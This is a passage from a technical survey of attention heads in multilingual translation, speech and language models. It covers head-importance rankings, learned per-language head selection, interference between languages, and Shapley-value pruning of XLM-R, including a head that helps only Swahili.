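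Using English as the only target makes the comparison fair, but it also gives the decoder nearly the same job for every language pair. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation*. They trained three translation models on TED talks in about 60 languages, one into English, one out of English and one for both. For each language pair, they computed the gradient scores of Michel and colleagues and correlated the resulting rankings between pairs. The table shows the average rank correlations for the two one-way models.

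| Type of head | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.871 | 0.806 |
| Decoder, attending to the translation so far | 0.959 | 0.771 |
| Encoder-decoder | 0.978 | 0.662 |

Two language pairs shared, on average, about nine of their ten most important encoder-decoder heads when translating into English, but only about six when translating out of it. Both models were trained on the same sentence pairs, with source and target swapped, so the small samples for rare languages are unlikely to explain the gap. Kim and colleagues had looked for language-specific heads in translation into English, where the decoder is least likely to have them.

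The encoder results are less clear. For translation into English, the overall rankings of encoder heads were similar across source languages, but two source languages shared only about seven of their top ten. Kim and colleagues' near-identical patterns across five languages would suggest less variation, though the two teams used different scores.

The rankings also seem to reflect how languages are related. When Chiang and colleagues grouped target languages by their decoder scores, Japanese, Korean and Chinese fell into the same group. In six of eight comparisons covering four lower-resource target languages, further training on such groups gave better translations than training on random groups. But Chiang and colleagues did not ablate any heads. A correlation of 0.66 could arise from many modest differences between languages, even if no head is needed by only one language.

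In *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed heads from a model that translates between English and German, French or Romanian. They fine-tuned a copy for each of the six directions and pruned it with trainable gates, much as Voita and colleagues had done. Each copy kept between 49 and 64 of its 144 heads, and pruning lowered BLEU by 0.28 on average. All six copies kept the same 45 heads, whereas fewer than one shared head would be expected if each copy had kept its heads at random. Most of the remaining heads were therefore shared, even with four target languages. However, all four languages are European, and functions could again have moved between heads while the gates closed.

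A shared head may still behave differently across languages. One encoder head in the fine-tuned models linked verbs to their objects with 65 percent accuracy when translating English into German, but 6 percent when translating German into English. A different head made this link more often for German sentences.

The heads that large language models use most for translation are also largely shared across languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined all 56 directions between eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They estimated how much each head contributes to the correct translation at the last token before the translation begins. In the Llama model, some heads were among the top 20 in all 56 directions. For each target language, ablating the ten most helpful heads lowered BLEU about twice as much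 as ablating random heads from the same layers. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) reports similar overlap in three smaller models, where 6 to 8 of the top ten heads were the same across several directions out of English. Lists of top heads are good for finding shared heads, but they could easily omit a head that matters only for Hindi.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found heads whose importance depends on whether the target language is English. They studied translation between English and ten other languages, including Swahili and Wolof, and separated the heads that carry the meaning of the sentence from those that determine the output language. The two sets barely overlapped, and each was much the same in all 20 directions. Ablating the top 1 percent of the output-language heads in Gemma-3-12B made translation out of English collapse,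 and the model mixed several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English, its output stayed in English and the quality declined more gradually. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the model's mostly English training, which makes English the default.

These output-language heads serve all the non-English targets, so they are not specific to French or Swahili, but their output differs by target. The top head's output was similar between directions with the same target language and mostly unrelated otherwise. Testing only translation into English, as Kim and colleagues did, would underrate such heads.

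Choosing components by language can help more clearly in other parts of a model. *Experts* are alternative blocks within a layer, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) describes pruning the experts of a translation model for 202 languages. Choosing which experts to keep for each language pair lowered chrF++, a translation score based mainly on matching characters, by only 0.2 points. Keeping the same experts for all languages did worse than a 3.3-billion-parameter model without experts. The contrast with Kim and colleagues' common ranking may arise because a model with experts learns during training where to send each token, while nothing in ordinary training assigns heads to languages.

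## Models trained to choose heads for each language or domain

In an ordinarily trained model, every language can use every head. In *Pay Better Attention to Attention*, Gong, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained translation and speech models that learn which heads to use for each language or data source. These models usually did better than models that share all their heads, sometimes by a wide margin. Gong and colleagues trained their models to specialise, whereas Kim and colleagues had looked for specialisation in an ordinarily trained model.

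### Interference

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measure interference by comparing the loss of a model trained on a single translation direction with the loss of a multilingual model on that same direction:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}}$$

If the loss is 2.0 for the first model and 2.1 for the second, $\mathcal{I}$ is −0.05, or 5 percent interference. A positive value means that the other languages help.

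Interference between languages depended heavily on model size. Shaham and colleagues trained models on 75 million sentence pairs, of which 15 million were English–Spanish. Interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables of token vectors). It disappeared at 176 million, and at about 700 million Spanish benefited from the other languages. With this much Spanish data, the other languages' similarity to Spanish hardly mattered. In translation into English, only the smallest model showed interference. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also attributes interference to limited capacity, together with low-quality data, rather than to the number of languages as such.

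In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer encoders on each of 83 languages and on every pair, deliberately keeping the models tiny to amplify interference between languages. Adding a second language raised the loss in every case except when Croatian was added to Bosnian, which lowered it slightly. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, but belonging to the same family made no clear difference. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the two-language models probably saw each language about half as often, which could raise the loss even if the languages did not compete for capacity.

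Researchers gave languages separate attention before they began looking for language-specific heads. In *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Task-Specific Attention*, Blackwood, Ballesteros and Ward (2018) used a recurrent network, the predecessor of the transformer, with a single attention mechanism instead of many heads. They gave each of four target languages its own attention weights, which added 1.2 percent to the parameters and raised BLEU by 0.5 to 0.9, averaged over five training runs. On one French-to-English test set, the model scored 30.12 BLEU with shared attention and 30.68 with separate attention, about a third of the way to the 31.80 scored by a model trained only on that direction. Separate weights for each pair of languages gained little, probably because each set then had too little training data.

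### Four heads out of eight

Gong and colleagues let the model learn how much to share heads between languages. Each layer has eight candidate heads, and each language uses four of them. The source language determines the choice in the encoder when translating into English, and the target language determines it in the decoder when translating out of English. The model chooses only self-attention heads, through which tokens attend to others in the same text. Choosing encoder-decoder heads as well brought no big improvement. This is surprising because Chiang and colleagues found that the rankings of these heads vary most between target languages.

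For each language and candidate head, the model stores two trainable numbers, $\phi_1$ for using the head and $\phi_0$ for leaving it out. Picking the larger one outright would give gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in either number usually leaves the pick unchanged. The model uses Gumbel-softmax sampling instead. It adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to both numbers, divides by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax:

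$$q = \frac{e^{(\phi_1+\varepsilon_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\phi_0+\varepsilon_0)/\tau} + e^{(\phi_1+\varepsilon_1)/\tau}}$$

For example, if the two noisy numbers are 1.3 for using the head and 0.8 for leaving it out, $q$ is 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature makes the choice close to yes-or-no, but the formula stays smooth, so training can adjust $\phi_1$ and $\phi_0$ along with the rest of the model. The noise makes the model try different selections. A penalty keeps the probability of choosing a head near one half, because each language needs four of the eight heads.

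The *subset strategy* takes the four heads with the highest $q$, whichever they are. The *group strategy* sorts the eight heads into four pairs and takes the better head from each pair. That leaves 16 possible selections per layer, against 70 for the subset strategy. Here is an invented example for two languages, where the slots are the four positions in the layer's output that the chosen heads fill:

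| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset, French | head 1 | head 2 | head 5 | head 7 |
| Subset, Russian | head 2 | head 3 | head 5 | head 8 |
| Group, French | head 1 (of 1, 2) | head 3 (of 3, 4) | head 6 (of 5, 6) | head 7 (of 7, 8) |
| Group, Russian | head 1 (of 1, 2) | head 4 (of 3, 4) | head 6 (of 5, 6) | head 8 (of 7, 8) |

Under the subset strategy, head 2 fills slot 2 for French and slot 1 for Russian. The output projection applies different weights to each slot, so the same head has different effects in the two languages. Under the group strategy, a head always fills the same slot.

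### Translation and speech recognition

The translation models cover 14 languages paired with English. The speech recognition models transcribe TEDx talks in eight languages and are scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. The table shows averages over languages.

| Model | BLEU, out of English | BLEU, into English | Word error rate |
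|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads, all shared | 20.1 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| Eight heads, all shared | 20.6 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
| Fixed heads for each language family | 20.9 | 23.6 | 49.4 |
| Adapters | 20.9 | 23.3 | 41.1 |
| Subset strategy | 20.9 | 23.3 | 44.7 |
| Group strategy | 21.0 | 23.5 | 40.0 |

(Adapters are small extra layers that each language gets on top of a finished shared model.)

In translation, the group strategy beats four shared heads by 0.9 BLEU out of English and 0.7 into English. But eight shared heads do slightly better than the group strategy into English, which suggests that having more heads matters more in that direction than separating the languages. Out of English, the group strategy still leads eight shared heads by 0.4 BLEU. The difference between the directions fits Shaham and colleagues' finding that interference is weaker into English. Most of the gain over four shared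 heads out of English came from the six languages with over 10 million sentence pairs, which improved by 1.4 BLEU, while the other eight improved by 0.4.

Learning which heads to use did not matter much for translation either. Fixed heads for each language family did about as well. However, that model has 20 heads per layer, and it puts Estonian and Finnish in different families even though they are closely related.

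The results for speech recognition are much stronger. The group strategy lowered the error rate in all eight languages. In Spanish the rate fell from 23.9 to 18.2 percent, and in Arabic it fell from 109.5 to 94.2 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors.) The strategy also did better than eight shared heads, by 6 points on average, and needed fewer parameters than adapters.

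The selection models' extra parameters could explain some of their gains. These models add full-width heads, and the plain eight-head model does not control for that because its heads are half as wide, which leaves it with as many parameters as the four-head model. In speech recognition, the added heads increase the parameters from 31 to 35 million, or about 13 percent. In translation, the total rises from 416 to 420 million, but the layer sizes imply that only about 31 million of these parameters are not embeddings. The added heads therefore increase the non-embedding parameters by roughly an eighth.

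In speech recognition, the model with fixed families also has 35 million parameters, and it gained nothing. However, it gives one set of heads to Arabic and another to the other seven languages to share, so those seven have no more heads than before. The result is good evidence that separating Arabic completely doesn't help, but it provides little evidence about how extra heads would affect the other languages.

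Increasing the number of candidate heads from four to eight greatly lowered the error rate. Beyond eight, the group strategy got slightly worse, while the subset strategy kept improving up to 16, where the two had close error rates. Gong and colleagues suggest that a larger pool leads to less sharing, and so to less transfer between languages.

### Choosing heads by domain

The same method can select heads by the source of the data. Gong and colleagues trained speech translation models on TEDx talks, European Parliament debates, and Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. The models used a selection of heads for each source and were scored in BLEU.

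| Model | TEDx talks | Common Voice | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads, all shared | 13.7 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| Eight heads, all shared | 13.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| Fixed heads for each domain | 11.5 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Adapters | 14.0 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Subset strategy | 13.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Group strategy | 15.6 | 19.6 | 20.8 |

The group strategy, which partially shares heads between domains, gains about 2 BLEU on each source. The model with fixed heads gives each domain four heads of its own. It is larger (39 million parameters against 36 million) but does worse than full sharing on all three sources, so this time parameter count cannot fully explain the gain.

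The subset strategy's weak result is harder to explain. It can select any set of heads that the group strategy can, and many others, yet it gained at most 0.6 BLEU. If finding the right heads for each domain were enough, it should have done about as well as the group strategy. Gong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the order of the heads, which only the group strategy preserves. If so, much of the group strategy's 2-point gain depends on each head always filling the same slot in the output.

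The domains also differ in target language, since all the Common Voice data used here is for translation into English, while the other two sources include other target languages. The heads selected for Common Voice may therefore be specialized for translating into English rather than for the domain. Testing the same translation directions in every domain would separate the effect of domain from that of target language.

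The effect is smaller in speech recognition. The group strategy lowered the word error rate from 42.7 to 41.0 percent on TEDx talks, from 38.3 to 36.4 percent on Common Voice and from 25.6 to 24.3 percent on the parliamentary debates. Pooling the data had already helped far more, since a model trained only on the debates had an error rate of 115 percent.

### Which languages share heads

Gong and colleagues counted how many heads each pair of languages shared in the eight-language speech recogniser under the group strategy. Languages with little training data tended to share more heads with well-resourced ones. Arabic and Russian, for instance, shared more with Italian than with most other languages. Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese shared fewer heads with each other in the decoder than in the encoder. Gong and colleagues' explanation is that low-resource languages benefit from what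 the model learns on well-resourced ones, while the Romance languages have enough data in this collection to do without this and lose some specificity by sharing.

Comparing the number of shared heads in the encoder and decoder can mislead, because the encoder has 12 layers and the decoder six. Each language uses 48 heads in the encoder and 24 in the decoder, so if languages shared the same proportion in both, the count would be half as large in the decoder. Sharing should also be compared with chance, since two languages that chose at random within every pair would still share half their heads on average. The training-data explanation is plausible but untested. A fairly direct test would be to retrain with less Spanish data and check whether Spanish then shares more heads.

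### Newer models that route attention by language

Several later models extend the idea with experts, the alternative blocks that NLLB-200 uses. *BLR-MoE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recogniser for English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic that detects the language and then selects weights for it. An earlier version did this only in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process positions one at a time. BLR-MoE adds separate value and output matrices for each language in the attention heads of the upper six layers. With this change, the average error rate on Common Voice recordings, which differ from the training data, fell from 30.2 to 28.0 percent. Also separating the query and key matrices raised it to 28.8 percent, so it seemed worth separating what a head passes on but not where it attends.

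Language detection can introduce errors, which Gong and colleagues avoided by giving the model the correct label. On Arabic recordings from Common Voice, the detector was right only 71 percent of the time. Restricting the model to its Arabic weights lowered the error rate on these recordings from 42.1 to 27.7 percent, a much larger improvement than separate attention had produced.

*MoLGE* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of similar languages with random groups, a control that would have been useful in the 2021 experiments. Its speech recogniser covers 495 languages and has 16 sets of small add-on weights, which modify both attention and feed-forward blocks. The character error rate was 29.3 percent without the sets, 25.8 percent when each set served a random group of languages, and 23.7 percent when each served a group of similar languages. More than half of the improvement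 therefore did not depend on which languages were grouped together. The remaining 2.1 points may partly reflect easier routing, since the model identified the right group 94 percent of the time with similar languages and 53 percent with random groups.

In text models, routing by domain often doesn't apply to attention. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) trains a router to recognise a text's domain, but only the feed-forward blocks have experts. *BAM! Just Like That* (2024) also has attention experts, copied from models trained on separate domains. *MoH* (2024) routes individual heads, but it chooses them for each token, without using language or domain labels.

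### Would an ordinary model separate its heads?

A model with Gong and colleagues' design would probably develop language-specific heads even if they were useless. Suppose the two heads in a pair start out equally good for Spanish and Russian, and the model happens to select one for Spanish and the other for Russian. Each head then trains more on its own language and gets better at it, which reinforces the selection. The model can't use both heads for both languages. Ordinary training has no comparable mechanism that makes heads specialize, so the similar rankings that Kim and colleagues found are compatible with the gains from separate heads.

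The gains may also depend on model size. Gong and colleagues' translation models have about 31 million parameters outside the embeddings. Shaham and colleagues found severe interference in models in this size range, but it disappeared in much larger ones. A larger model might therefore have less to gain from separating languages.

Some large language models seem to benefit from more sharing between languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models do better in languages whose tokens use similar experts to English tokens in the middle layers. Steering other languages towards experts often active on English tasks improved performance, while promoting experts specialised in multilingual text made it worse. These results concern experts rather than heads, but they are a reason not to assume that more separation between languages is better.

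A better way to look for existing specialisation is to learn a multiplier for each head of a finished model, without changing the heads themselves. Liu and colleagues did this for languages with 14 to 20 heads per model. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) does it for text classification datasets. Two heads in layer 15 received large positive weights on every dataset, while the weights of others changed much on only one. On the Web dataset, one of the reweighted heads attended only to the label "Phishing", but its attention had no clear pattern on the other datasets.

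## A head in XLM-R that helps only Swahili

XLM-R is an encoder trained in the ordinary way on 100 languages. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ranked its heads in *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks* and got nearly the same order in every language they tested. A year later, Held and Yang found a head in XLM-R that helps in Swahili but does harm in 14 other languages. Ma and colleagues were unlikely to find it because they did not test Swahili, and their gradient score is the same for a helpful head and an equally harmful one.

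### Rankings by gradient

Ma and colleagues studied 144-head versions of XLM-R and multilingual BERT on three tasks, each in nine languages: labelling parts of speech, finding names, and picking out details such as the destination in a flight request. For each language, they trained a copy of the model on the task, then computed gradient scores on separate text. In XLM-R, the rank correlations between languages were 0.94 to 0.97 for parts of speech and 0.86 to 0.97 for names. They were lower in multilingual BERT, where the lowest was 0.38, between Hebrew and Urdu for names.

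These rankings differ in training data as well as language. Each comes from a separately trained copy of the model, and the datasets for names ranged from 800 training examples in Japanese to 289,741 in Urdu. The low correlations for Urdu may be due more to its dataset than to the language.

The team then pruned up to 12 of the lowest-ranked heads, retrained the model, and reported the best result. When they trained on one language and tested on another, part-of-speech scores rose by an average of 0.91 points in multilingual BERT and 1.78 in XLM-R. Picking the best of up to 12 attempts inflates any method's scores, but random pruning had the same advantage and still lowered multilingual BERT's scores in all eight languages when the training language was English. Removing the highest-ranked heads did little more damage than removing random ones, except in Japanese, where the score fell by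 22 points. The remaining heads probably compensated during retraining.

Held and Yang object to this retraining because many different sets of heads can reach the same performance after it. They kept all the weights fixed and looked for heads whose removal improves a trained model. They hypothesised that some interference comes from heads that specialise in patterns of one language and add noise when the model processes another.

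### The Shapley value of a head

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are heads and the winnings are accuracy. Start with every head switched off and switch them on one at a time, in some order. Each head gets credit for the change in accuracy when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

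$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ V(S_\pi^h \cup \{h\}) - V(S_\pi^h) \Big]$$

$N$ is the number of heads, $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $S_\pi^h$ is the set of heads switched on before head $h$ in order $\pi$. $V(S)$ is the accuracy with only the heads in $S$ switched on, minus the accuracy with none switched on.

An invented model has three heads, P, Q and R, and gets 33 percent of the answers right when all three are off. P and Q do the same job, so switching on either one adds 30 points, and switching on both also adds 30. R adds nothing alone. When R is on too, the gain falls to 24 points with one of P and Q, and to 27 with both. The table shows the credit each head gets in each of the six orders in which the heads can be switched on.

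| Order of switching on | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 30 | 0 | −3 |
| P, R, Q | 30 | 3 | −6 |
| Q, P, R | 0 | 30 | −3 |
| Q, R, P | 3 | 30 | −6 |
| R, P, Q | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| R, Q, P | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **15** | **15** | **−3** |

The values add up to 27, the three heads' combined contribution. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists other properties that make the division fair. A component that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable components get equal values, and the value on a combined test is the sum of the values on its parts. Because of that last property, Shapley values on mixed-language text have the same averaging problem as any other score. Held and Yang avoid it by scoring each language separately.

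Ablating one head at a time gives different results. Removing P from the full model lowers performance by only 3 points, because Q compensates, and removing Q also lowers it by 3. Removing R raises it by 3. An unsigned score would be the same for all three heads, so a pruning method that used it might well remove P and keep R. Ordinary ablation scores do have a sign, but they miss the large contributions of P and Q that Shapley values capture.

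*Causal Head Gating* (2025) also classifies heads by the direction of their effect, as facilitating, irrelevant or interfering. Switching off the interfering heads one by one kept raising the probability the model assigned to the correct answer until none of them were left.

### Approximating the values for 144 heads

The 144 heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations, too many to test, so Held and Yang adapted an approximation that Ghorbani and Zou had developed for image-recognition networks. In one of those networks, removing the 10 filters with the highest estimated values, out of 17,216, cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, which shows that the approximation can find components that matter.

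It uses a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, it starts from the complete model and removes heads one by one, recording how much accuracy changes at each step.

Held and Yang end each pass once fewer than half the heads remain. A model that has lost most of its heads performs badly whichever head is removed next, so little can be learned from the later steps. The cutoff also changes what the score measures. If every pass ended after one removal, each head's score would be its ablation effect, which in the invented model is 3, 3 and −3. Stopping halfway gives a compromise between the ablation effect and the full Shapley value, weighted towards what a head does in a mostly intact network.

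Sampling for a head stops as soon as its sign is clear. The test uses a bound on the gap between the average so far, $\hat{\mu}$, and the true average $\mu$:

$$|\hat{\mu} - \mu| \le \sigma_t \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R \ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of samples and $\sigma_t$ their standard deviation. A head counts as helpful or harmful once the right-hand side is smaller than $|\hat{\mu}|$. Held and Yang set $R$, the largest possible range of the effect, to 1, and $\delta$, the allowed probability of error, to 0.1. The second term is then about $10.2/t$, so classifying a head that changes accuracy by one percentage point takes more than 1,000 samples.

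When sampling stops, the error bound can still be almost as large as the estimated value. The sign of a head's value is therefore more reliable than its size, and the ranking of the helpful heads is approximate. The bound also covers only the error from randomly sampling orders. Every order uses the same 512 examples per language, and a different 512 might change the sign for some heads. However, three separate runs marked the same heads as harmful.

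All this took several days on one graphics card, and Held and Yang estimate that it required about 100 times as much computation as gradient scores. To save time, they suggest using gradients to find the heads that matter, then Shapley values to determine whether each one helps or hurts.

### The fifth head of layer six

Held and Yang trained the 144-head version of XLM-R on English XNLI pairs and scored its heads on translations of the same 512 pairs in all 15 languages. Most heads had values near zero. The head rankings correlated strongly among 14 of the languages, but Swahili was a clear outlier.

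The fifth head of layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative value for each of the 14 other languages. In all 14, it was one of the two most harmful heads in the model. The invented head C had a similar pattern, lowering the loss in Swahili and raising it in English. An equally weighted average over the 15 languages would almost certainly mark the real head for removal too.

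This head only loosely fits the usual idea of a language-specific head. Held and Yang call the negative values strong but say only that the Swahili value is positive, so there is better evidence that the head does harm in 14 other languages than that it helps much in Swahili.

Held and Yang looked for an explanation in the head's attention. In one Swahili example, it connects the *ishi* in "Mimi huishi" with the *ishi* in "Ninaishi", two forms of "I live". They describe *ishi* as a suffix that the tokenizer split off incorrectly, but in Swahili it is the verb stem. Linking the same verb in two sentences would be useful for XNLI, where the model has to compare them. It might be especially useful in translated data, because Conneau and colleagues had the two sentences of each pair translated separately, so the same English verb could come out in different forms. But this is only one example,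 and the link may not be typical. The first version of the paper, posted in 2022, presented it as the head's unique behaviour in Swahili, while the published 2023 version adds that it is infrequent there.

The other evidence covers the whole dataset. Each input contains separators, which mark where sentences begin and end. When a head puts most of its weight on separators, this is commonly taken to mean that its function doesn't apply to the text. Held and Yang counted the inputs in which every token attended mainly to separators. These made up 56 percent of inputs for Swahili and an average of 41 percent for the other languages, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so Swahili is well outside the normal range.

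If separator attention means that a head is idle, this head is idle more often in the one language it helps. Held and Yang conclude that it supports a rare pattern in Swahili, perhaps one that comes from poor tokenization, and adds noise to the other languages. The idleness could explain why the head does less damage in Swahili, but not why its value there is above zero. The *ishi* example is the only evidence about why the value is positive.

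Four heads were among the 20 most helpful in every language, and these shared heads were easier to interpret. The highest-ranked, the ninth head of layer two, matches words in one sentence with near-synonyms in the other in all five languages that Held and Yang illustrate. In the 2022 version of the paper, only two heads met this criterion, and the higher-ranked one was in layer four. The change could be due to imprecise estimates of how much the helpful heads contribute. The Swahili head is the same in both versions.

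### Pruning with each language's own scores

For each language, Held and Yang removed every head with a clearly negative Shapley value, between four and nine heads on XNLI, and measured accuracy on the test set. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random or by lowest gradient score. The table gives XNLI accuracy for some of the languages. The last column gives accuracy when they used the English Shapley values to choose which heads to remove for every language.

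| Language | Full model | Random | Gradient | Shapley, own language | Shapley, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| German | 76.8 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Greek | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Chinese | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| Urdu | 65.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Swahili | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

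Pruning by a language's own Shapley values raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages, all except Greek, Spanish and Swahili. Because the test pairs were not used to choose the heads, this is good evidence that the model contained harmful heads. Random pruning lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Pruning by gradient scores raised it by only 0.4 points on average and lowered the Greek score by 2.6. Gradient scores identify heads to which the model is insensitive, so removing them changes little.

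The Shapley ranking was also useful for heavier pruning. With 44 percent of the heads left, accuracy was 12.2 points higher than with the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking was better when more than 80 percent of the heads were removed, though neither model did much better than guessing at that point. The Shapley estimates come from networks with at least about half their heads, so there was no reason to expect them to work with so few.

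The second task, labelling parts of speech, covered only 13 languages because the collection lacked data for Swahili and Thai. Six languages had heads with negative values, and pruning those heads raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Most of that gain came from Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2 to 62.6. The other five languages gained between 1.3 and 2.2 points.

The Chinese result is weaker evidence for language-specific interference than its size suggests. Removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy to 55.3, about two-fifths of the gain. XLM-R seems to have a particular problem with this task. When Ma and colleagues trained on English parts of speech and tested on Chinese, XLM-R scored only 41.1, against 59.9 for multilingual BERT. They blame its tokenizer, which is more likely to misjudge word boundaries in a script without spaces. Many heads may lower accuracy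 in Chinese simply because they process badly divided words.

### Pruning other languages by English scores

On XNLI, English scores were an excellent guide to pruning heads for the other languages, which suggests that most harmful heads are not specific to a language. Removing the four heads with negative English values improved results in 14 of the 15 languages, and the average gain was again 1.59 points. German and Urdu did better with the English selection than with their own.

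Held and Yang attribute most of this success to the fifth head of layer six. This head is harmful in English and 13 of the other languages, so removing it helps in nearly every language. For most of the languages, a separate ranking adds little.

Arabic, Bulgarian, Spanish, French, Hindi and Russian each lost one to three more heads under their own scores than under the English ones, yet each language's accuracy is the same to the first decimal in both experiments. Either removing the extra heads made almost no difference in any of the six, or some figures were copied from one table to the other.

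Swahili was the only language that did not gain. Its accuracy went from 63.4 to 63.3 with the English selection and to 63.8 with its own. This pattern would be expected if English scores removed a head that Swahili needs, but the differences are tiny. On the 5,010 test pairs, they amount to about five more wrong answers with the English selection and about 19 fewer with Swahili's own. Held and Yang mark neither difference as significant.

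The random baselines suggest that such differences are weak evidence. Removing five random heads left Swahili at 63.5, averaged over 10 selections, while removing four gave 60.7 in the other experiment. Removing fewer heads should not do more damage, so these averages are probably uncertain by more than the half-point difference between the English and Swahili selections.

The two selections also differ in more than one head, so the English selection could have removed a head that helps Swahili slightly along with others that hurt it slightly, leaving Swahili performance almost unchanged. Removing only the fifth head of layer six and testing on Swahili would isolate that head's effect. The effect could still be small, because the Shapley value averages over networks that lack up to half their heads. A head can have a positive value because it compensates for missing heads, even if removing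 it from the full network changes little.

Part-of-speech tagging shows the failure of English scores more clearly. No head had a negative value for English, so someone using English scores to choose which heads to remove would have removed none and missed the gains in Arabic, Greek, French, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The model had trained on this task in English and already got 95.7 percent of the English labels right, so no head could have been lowering English accuracy by much.

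### Swahili, scarce data or one training run

Swahili had the least training text of the 15 languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, lists 1.6 GiB of Swahili, 5.7 of Urdu and 300.8 of English. The head might therefore reflect how the model learns from very little text and have nothing to do with Swahili grammar, a question Held and Yang do not settle.

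Urdu provides some evidence that scarce text alone does not explain the Swahili result. It has the second-smallest amount of text, but its head values correlate strongly with those of the other languages. However, Urdu has more than three times as much text as Swahili, and the model may also learn some of what helps with Urdu from Hindi, a close relative with 20.2 GiB of text. Swahili has no close relative in XNLI. Word structure alone is not a convincing explanation either, because Turkish also builds long words from many parts and shows no comparable deviation.

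The head's values may also depend on one round of training. The 2019 paper reports an average XNLI accuracy of 76.2 percent for XLM-R at this size, compared with 73.6 for Held and Yang's copy before pruning and 75.2 after it. For Swahili, the figures are 66.5, 63.4 and 63.8. Pruning closed only part of the gap to the better-trained copy. Some of the harmful heads could be harmless in a copy trained again on the same English examples.

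Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, reduced this risk by training only small add-on weights and leaving the original model unchanged. They applied the method to two English models, scoring each head on 67 grammatical constructions. Related constructions often relied on similar heads, and removing the top 10 of 144 heads for a construction had a large effect on accuracy. A head's value can therefore vary a good deal between constructions within one language. A head that looks specific to Swahili could instead be specific to a construction that Swahili text uses more often.

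Training several copies of XLM-R on the English task, with different random seeds, would show whether the fifth head of layer six keeps its pattern. This would take little computation compared with the Shapley estimates. Testing whether the pattern comes from Swahili itself or from its scarce training data would take much more. It would require training the encoder from scratch with, for example, Turkish cut to 1.6 GiB, and checking whether some head then helps only Turkish.

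## Language-specific heads in Aya-23, Llama-3.2 and Mistral

Held and Yang needed several days to estimate Shapley values for a model with 144 heads. Large language models have many more heads and take far longer to run, so Liu and colleagues went back to the gradient score and changed it to leave out harmful effects. They scored heads in three text-generating models, covering ten languages each in Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and seven in Mistral-7B. Aya-23-8B comes from Cohere, whose earlier model Aya-101 covered 101 languages. The developers cut the number to 23 after finding that so many languages hurt performance (Naufil, 2026, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*). Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and officially supports eight languages. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads and some multilingual training.

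For every language, the study found a small group of heads whose removal does much more damage than removing random heads. It is harder to tell whether these heads are specific to that language.

### From the ablation score to LAHIS

LAHIS, short for Language Attention Head Importance Scores, approximates the ablation score on text $X_c$ in one language $c$. Like the gradient score, it replaces the measured rise in loss with the straight-line estimate from the slope and averages the size of that estimate over the examples. Liu and colleagues then add a filter that keeps an example only if the slope is negative, meaning that closing the gate would raise the loss:

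$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_c}\left[\, \left| g_h \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h} \right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h} < 0\right) \right]$$

The gate $g_h$ stays at 1, and the last factor is 1 when the slope is negative and 0 otherwise. One forward and backward pass over a few hundred thousand tokens of Wikipedia scores all the heads for a language.

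The filter removes harmful heads from the top of the ranking but creates a new distortion. The table shows three invented heads on four passages, assuming the straight-line estimate is exact.

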